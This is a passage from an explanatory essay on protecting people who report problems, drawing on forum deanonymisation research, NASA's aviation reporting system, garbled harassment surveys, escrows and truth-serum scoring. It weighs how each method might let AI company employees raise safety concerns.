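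Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen (2024) showed in *Anonymity and Identity Online* that the usernames revealed IP addresses, including the administrator's. Using only public pages, they linked 66.1% of roughly seven million posts to 47,630 addresses. An IP address does not necessarily identify one person, because many people can share an address and one person can use several. But an address can point to a university, and posts from the same address, read together, can sometimes reveal an individual. The researchers did not try to identify individuals.

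The researchers used the addresses to study where abuse came from. Text classifiers labelled 11.8% of posts as toxic, 3.3% as misogynistic and 3.1% as hate speech. About 15% of posts came from university networks, including those of all the top-ranked American universities. Posts from university networks were only slightly less likely to be abusive than posts from home connections. The forum had a higher share of hate speech than 95% of Reddit's 1,000 most popular discussion groups.

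Most people on Reddit don't use their real names either, so anonymity alone can't explain that difference. But Reddit users normally keep one username and can build a reputation under it, while the economists started over in every discussion. In Times Higher Education's *Controversial economics discussion board back online after outage* (2026), Ederer also blamed a lack of moderation. He said the forum had once given poorly connected students useful information about interviews, job offers and salaries, but that abuse increasingly crowded it out.

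Abusive posts aren't necessarily candid, since some people may have written them to get a reaction. Ederer and colleagues found that when someone's first new topic got more attention, posts from the same address increased over the next three days. This suggests that people can enjoy an audience even when nobody knows who they are, so in the model, hiding a name may not remove all of the reward for saying something startling.

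The study exposed harmless users as well as abusive ones. A critic quoted in Times Higher Education's *‘Toxic’ anonymous online posts linked to university IP addresses* called this "deeply unethical" because most users were good-natured. Ederer replied that the researchers were not hacking. Some posts were 12 years old, and the users who wrote them could not have known that anyone would find a way to trace them. An AI employee who speaks anonymously today faces the same risk, because a company can keep an article and search for its source again when it has better tools.

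The forum changed how it assigned usernames the day after the researchers released a summary of their paper in May 2023, and again the day after they first presented it in July. The same three researchers wrote in *Anonymous Attention and Abuse* (2025) that the announcement had "significantly changed the content and discourse" on the site. They gave no figures, so it isn't clear whether abuse, useful news or both decreased.

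Fewer economists seem to read the forum now, but the exposure may not be the reason. In a survey described in *Report on the Status of Social Media Use in Economics* (Bresnahan, Archibong and colleagues, 2025), 5.8% of the 1,375 economists who responded said they were current readers. Ederer was on the committee that wrote the report. Fewer than 8% of those invited replied, and some readers may not have wanted to admit to visiting a site with a bad reputation. Google searches for the forum had also been falling for about eight years, starting well before the exposure. But posting had surged after the pandemic began, mostly on subjects unrelated to jobs, so falling searches don't necessarily mean that the remaining users posted less.

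## Can a reporting system protect people and still be checked?

The economists' forum neither kept its users anonymous nor let readers judge them by their past posts. Other systems try to protect people more reliably while still giving the recipient something to check. An outsider can question the person reporting and then delete their name. A computer can add random errors to everyone's answers. A third party can hold each report until a second one arrives. A survey can pay people for honest answers.

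### Deleting the name after asking questions

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Its pilots and air traffic control had misunderstood each other. NASA (2021) recounts that a United Airlines crew had experienced the same misunderstanding six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. That crew told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

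The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following year. Because the FAA could punish pilots, it asked NASA, the American space agency, to receive the reports. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* explains that NASA had no power to regulate or punish anyone in aviation.

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days. They combine it with any others about the same event and sometimes phone the sender to clarify a detail. NASA then removes everything that identifies the sender, returns the part of the form that has the sender's name as proof of filing, and destroys the original.

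These reports are confidential rather than anonymous, because NASA knows the sender's name at first. Senders have to trust NASA's analysts until the analysts delete the name, but after that nobody can steal it from NASA or force NASA to reveal it. The analysts have to ask their questions before they delete the name, because afterward they can't call the sender.

Pilots who file a report also get limited immunity. If the FAA hears about the same mistake from someone else, such as a controller, it can still find that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't fine the pilot or suspend their certificate if the case meets four conditions. The violation must have been accidental, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. And the pilot must have sent NASA a report within ten days of the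 violation, or of becoming aware of it.

By the end of 2023, NASA had received more than two million reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts. After one alert, Los Angeles airport promised to repaint, enlarge and move an "X" on the ground so that pilots wouldn't mistake the area for one in use. After another, an FAA office confirmed that two of its charts gave conflicting information about a holding pattern and arranged to correct them. The airport and the FAA office could check these reports without knowing the pilots' names, by looking at the paint or comparing the charts. But NASA can't order anyone to fix a problem, and the number of alerts doesn't show how many accidents they prevented.

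The reports also can't show how often something goes wrong. NASA received about 400 a month in the system's early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. The number of reports depends on how many people fly, how many know about the system and how easy it is to submit a report. It probably also depends on the immunity, which is worth more to a pilot whose mistake showed up on a controller's screen than to one whose mistake nobody saw.

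NASA used a separate survey of pilots to try to measure how often problems occurred, but protecting privacy had drawbacks there too. In GAO's *Aviation Safety*, Congress's auditors approved of much of the survey's design but found that some of NASA's choices to protect pilots' privacy complicated the analysis. NASA also released only redacted data to the public to keep the answers confidential, according to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009).

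A similar intermediary for AI is still only a proposal. It would best suit reports of single incidents, such as the engineer's account of the shortened safety test. The intermediary could question her, obtain the test logs and check them before deleting her name. If it deleted her name first and the logs turned out to be ambiguous, nobody could ask her what she had seen.

Three differences from aviation would make this harder. Pilots mainly need protection from the FAA, which can promise not to punish them, whereas the engineer needs protection from her employer. The FAA's immunity also covers people's own accidental mistakes, but someone may have cut the safety test short on purpose. Finally, NASA removes the airline's name as well as the pilot's, and a report about a confusing chart could have come from many airlines. But only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so a description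 of how an unreleased model behaved could reveal the company and then perhaps the team.

### Adding noise to the answers

Suppose a company asks 100 employees whether they have seen anyone skip a safety test. Before anybody sees the answers, a computer changes a random 20% of the "no" answers to "yes". It leaves every "yes" alone. If 36% of the records then say "yes", the true share is

(0.36 − 0.20)/0.80 = 20%

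With this method, called garbling, about 20 of the 36 recorded "yes" answers are genuine and the computer added the other 16, so each has only a 56% chance of being genuine. If the records leak, an employee with a recorded "yes" can plausibly say the computer added it.

The protection makes the estimate less precise. With 100 respondents, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 6 points, compared with 4 if the company used the answers unchanged. The company would need about 225 respondents to bring the error back down to 4 points.

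Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2018), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, explain why an organisation may need noise in its actions as well as its records. In their model, a boss relies on a witness to report a misbehaving manager, and the manager threatens to retaliate against the witness if the boss steps in. If the boss steps in only after a complaint, any intervention reveals that the witness complained, so the threat keeps the witness silent.

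The boss can weaken a manager's threat to punish witnesses by sometimes inspecting without a complaint. If witnesses complain about 10% of managers, and the boss inspects all of those managers and 20% of the others, 36% of inspections follow a complaint. A manager who punished the witness after every inspection would usually be punishing someone who had not complained.

The model allows for witnesses who make false accusations. The boss should start with weak penalties and add noise until people are willing to complain, then keep the noise constant and strengthen the penalties. The boss can use the change in complaints as penalties rise to estimate bounds on the true amount of misconduct.

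### Garbling in Bangladeshi garment factories

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested garbling at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers randomly assigned workers either to answer directly or to have their answers garbled at a rate of 20%.

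| Behaviour by the supervisor | Workers who reported it in a standard interview | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

These increases exclude the "yes" answers that the system added. Reports of physical and sexual harassment almost quadrupled, while reports of threats rose by 45%. The increases were nearly equal in percentage points, so the percentages differ mostly because so few workers had reported physical or sexual harassment when asked directly.

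The researchers also tried two simpler ways to reassure people. Some interviewers chatted about family and hobbies before the sensitive questions, and some didn't ask which team the worker belonged to. Neither clearly increased reporting on its own. Without knowing workers' teams, the researchers also couldn't tell how many supervisors were responsible.

In the researchers' model, garbling encourages honest answers because a leaked "yes" is weaker evidence that the worker actually said "yes". Saying "no" also becomes less safe, since the system might record it as a "yes" anyway. A harassed worker therefore gains less by answering "no".

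This works only if people understand the system and trust whoever runs it. About 9% of the workers in the garbled group got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. When Boudreau and colleagues counted those workers as "no" answers, garbling still raised reports by 3.6 to 3.8 points. The interviewers also had to hear each worker's true answer and enter it with a code. One interviewer didn't follow the procedure, so the researchers discarded 101 interviews.

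There were no records of harassment to compare with the answers, so some of the extra reports could be false. Garbling raised men's reports of threats by about 12 points and women's by only about 3. Men were also more likely to gain if a supervisor lost his job, so some may have made false reports for that reason. But men with enough schooling for promotion didn't consistently respond more strongly to garbling than men without it, which is some evidence against this explanation.

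Workers in the garbled group also heard that "it's safe to report an issue", and may have responded to this reassurance rather than to the noise. But the two groups gave similar answers to a later question about supervisors blocking requests for leave, which everyone answered directly. A general increase in trust should have changed those answers too.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) planned a stronger test in *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*. It compares garbling rates of 1% and 20% among 5,377 workers, with similar reassurances in every group. If workers respond to the amount of protection, the higher rate should produce more reports. The researchers also planned to ask about fatal accidents at the factories and compare the answers with newspaper reports, which would show whether garbling leads people to report things that never happened. They had already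 repeated their main result in two other surveys.

### When respondents add the noise themselves

An older method, randomised response, lets people add the noise themselves, so they don't have to trust a computer. In one version, each respondent secretly flips a coin, says "no" if it lands tails and answers truthfully if it lands heads. Because the flip is secret, nobody can check whether people follow the instructions.

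*Measuring Voter Turnout by Using the Randomized Response Technique* (Holbrook and Krosnick, 2010) found that many didn't. The study asked 2,012 Americans to use this version to report whether they had voted in 2002. In a separate group who answered directly, 59.5% said they had voted, so about 30% of the coin flippers should have said "yes". But 52% did, which implies a turnout of more than 100%. A telephone survey that used another version of the method estimated turnout at 112%.

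In the 2002 survey, the estimate for people with a university degree was 130%, and the gap between the two methods was larger for them than for people who hadn't finished high school, so difficult instructions weren't the only problem. Perhaps people who had voted didn't want to say "no" just because of a coin toss.

Chuang, Dupas and colleagues also found that many people ignored the instructions in tests of randomised response in Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire (*Sex, lies, and measurement*, 2021). If people refuse to give an embarrassing answer when the coin toss requires it, anyone who does give that answer is probably telling the truth, and the method no longer protects them.

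*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) reports laboratory experiments in which having the system garble answers worked better than asking direct questions. Randomised response did better than the paper's theory predicted. False accusations slightly but persistently biased the estimates of how much each method helped.

### Could AI companies garble staff surveys?

Garbling suits questions about how many employees hold an opinion or have seen a problem. An outside organisation could use it to ask staff whether they think their company's newest model is too dangerous to release. The results would be more informative than a count of the sources in a news story. Software for garbled surveys exists, such as Safely Report, but using it to ask AI staff about risk is still only a proposal.

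The designers would have to decide which answer needs protection. The Bangladeshi system changed only "no" to "yes", so a recorded "no" was always genuine. That makes sense for harassment, where "yes" is the dangerous answer. But some AI researchers may be embarrassed to say the risk is high, and others to say it is low. Changing 20% of answers in each direction would protect both groups, but with 100 respondents and a true share of 20%, the standard error would rise to about 8 points.

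Garbling would be most damaging in small surveys. If Anthropic had garbled the answers of the 16 staff it asked about Claude Opus 4.6, the standard error on a true share of 20% would have been about 15 points instead of 10. The company also couldn't have contacted the five who gave worrying answers, because it wouldn't have known which answers were genuine.

Deciding in advance exactly how many answers to change can reduce the noise. If the computer selects exactly 20 of the 100 respondents, instead of giving each a separate 20% chance, the standard error falls from about 6 points to about 4.5. But anyone who obtains the records and knows this number can learn more from them. For example, if exactly 20 of the 100 records say "yes", nobody outside the selected group said "yes".

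Asking the same question repeatedly creates another risk, because the recorded answers can together reveal a person's true answer. If the computer makes a new choice each month, someone who always says "no" has only a 0.8% chance of three recorded "yes" answers in a row. If 20% of people would truly answer "yes", a person with three in a row would be a genuine "yes" 97% of the time. The system can avoid this by reusing its first choice for each person whenever it repeats the question.

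A garbled answer is also weak grounds for acting against anyone. Boudreau and colleagues estimated a physical harassment rate of 5.7% from the garbled answers. At that rate, only about 23% of the recorded "yes" answers were genuine. The researchers suggest mild responses, such as training a manager or reviewing that manager more closely. An AI company could respond to a garbled report of a skipped test by checking the team's logs, which would do little harm if the report were false.

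### Waiting for a second report

NASA's analysts combine reports when they happen to receive several about the same event. An escrow instead holds each report and releases it only if another one matches. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed this mainly for sexual harassment. A victim would give her complaint to a trusted third party, who would pass it on only if enough other people accused the same person.

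They want to help people who would support an accusation but don't want to make the first one. They compare these people to hungry penguins at the edge of an ice floe, each unwilling to dive first in case there is a killer whale in the water. With an escrow, no one has to make an accusation alone, and accusers don't know whether they were first.

Matched reports should also be easier to believe. Someone who makes an accusation after reading about another one may be copying it. Two reports of the same behaviour are more convincing when neither person has seen the other's, unless the two agreed on a story beforehand. This could reduce recipients' doubts about anonymous reports.

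Ayres and Unkovic knew of no working escrow for accusations in 2012, but they describe similar systems with very different results. At Yale in 2004, 773 people secretly listed 5,143 students they were attracted to, and the system found 856 matches. In Nebraska, people involved in lawsuits deposited 252 secret settlement offers, but only one case settled that way. Callisto, an American nonprofit, later built a matching system for people reporting sexual assault at universities.

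The number of matches doesn't show whether an escrow helps, because some people who use it would otherwise have complained openly. If nobody else comes forward, their complaints stay in escrow. Ayres and Unkovic point out that this protects an offender with only one victim, so they would let people withdraw a complaint and file it directly at any time.

Rare events and small teams make matches less likely. Suppose each witness to an event has a 10% chance of reporting it openly and a 30% chance of depositing a report in an escrow that requires two. If the witnesses decide independently, the company's chances of hearing about it are as follows.

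| Witnesses | Open reporting | Escrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 9% |
| 4 | 34% | 35% |
| 10 | 65% | 85% |

With four witnesses, tripling their willingness to report barely makes up for the escrow's requirement that two reports match. The escrow also does little to hide who reported once it releases the reports, since the employer would know that two of the four witnesses had spoken.

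Boudreau and colleagues thought escrows were unlikely to help in the factories they studied, because victims seemed isolated. When a team had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, the chance that it had a second was only 8%. That figure is based on a median of seven workers per team, but whole teams averaged 53. At the estimated rate of 7.7%, a team of that size would have about four people willing to report sexual harassment. An escrow open to everyone might therefore produce many more matches than would be expected from the 8% figure.

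Ayres and Unkovic suggested escrows for whistleblowers too, though using one for AI safety is untested. An escrow can match harassment complaints by the name of the accused, but two employees might describe the same safety lapse as "a shortened evaluation" and "pressure to release early". Somebody would probably have to read the reports to match them, and would then know their contents and who sent them.

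An escrow might work better for open letters, because many people can share an opinion even if only four saw a particular event. Employees could sign on condition that the organisers publish their names only once 200 colleagues have also signed. People afraid of standing out would then have less reason to sign anonymously. If only 150 signed, though, the public would learn nothing, and the organisers would still have the names of 150 worried employees.

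### Paying for honest answers

The Bayesian truth serum, a method the researcher Dražen Prelec published in 2004, is meant to reward honesty, whereas the systems described so far are meant to make it less dangerous. People give their own answer and predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, and accurate predictions earn a separate reward.

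Suppose 30% of researchers admit to a bad practice, but the typical prediction was 15%. A "yes" then scores the natural logarithm of 30/15, or about 0.69, and a "no" scores the natural logarithm of 70/85, or about −0.19. The method relies on people treating their own behaviour as evidence about others. Someone who has done something tends to think it is more common than other people realise, so they expect "yes" to be the surprisingly common answer. If everyone else answers honestly, answering honestly should therefore give the highest score.

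John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed more than 2,000 American academic psychologists in *Measuring the Prevalence of Questionable Research Practices With Incentives for Truth Telling* (2012). The survey was anonymous for everyone. The researchers promised to donate to a charity each psychologist chose, and told some of them that honest answers would increase the donation.

The incentive raised most of the admission rates. The share who admitted presenting an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it rose from 27% to 35%, and the share who admitted falsifying data rose from 0.6% to 1.7%, although that last increase involved few people. These psychologists were already anonymous, so the result suggests that anonymity hadn't made all of them candid. Because the incentive was a donation to charity, the researchers could pay it without knowing anyone's name.

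The researchers had no records to show which answers were true. Their survey linked to Prelec's paper but didn't explain the full scoring method. The psychologists may simply have believed that lying would cost a charity money. If so, the method worked because they trusted the researchers, and it might not work for employees who distrust whoever is asking.

The truth serum could be useful for distant risks because it can score an answer without waiting for the outcome. A survey like AI Impacts' could ask researchers whether they put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% and what share of their colleagues would say the same. This proposal would reward candour, but it wouldn't make anyone better informed. It doesn't hide names, so an employee would still need some other protection. And if staff expect their colleagues to give the company's preferred answer, honest answers may no longer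 score highest.

### Scoring forecasts under a pseudonym

For forecasts that can be checked soon, a survey can reward accuracy directly. A common method is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance expects a penalty of 0.16 if they say so and 0.1825 if they say 5% instead.

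The difference is (0.20 − 0.05)². In general, shading a forecast adds (r − b)² to the expected penalty, which is the same as the first term in the model from the first section. If m is the weight that the forecaster gives to the score, the report becomes

r = ((1 + m)b + λn)/(1 + m + λ)

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 20% (b = 20%), with n = 5% and λ = 2. They report 10% when nobody scores their forecasts and 15% when m = 3, so scoring halves the understatement from 10 percentage points to 5. Hiding their name would remove the remaining 5 points if they trusted the protection completely.

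If the survey gives a prize only to the most accurate forecaster, people may give unusual forecasts to avoid sharing it, as Laster and colleagues' model predicts. Paying everyone according to their own score removes this incentive.

A lasting pseudonym lets readers see a forecaster's record without knowing who the forecaster is. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus already score people who use pseudonyms. An AI company employee could predict under a pseudonym whether a model will pass a certain test by next June, and readers could use the employee's earlier predictions to judge how much to trust the new one. But every comment posted under the same pseudonym gives outsiders more evidence for identifying the person behind it, as the results for Hacker News users suggest. A string of unusually good forecasts about one company's models could also make that company suspect an insider.

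Scoring can't directly help with forecasts of human extinction, but researchers could ask pseudonymous forecasters to estimate that risk and give more weight to those with good records on AI questions that have been settled. Whether that would improve the estimates is unknown, because someone who predicts next year's test results well may be no better than anyone else at judging what happens after AI surpasses people.
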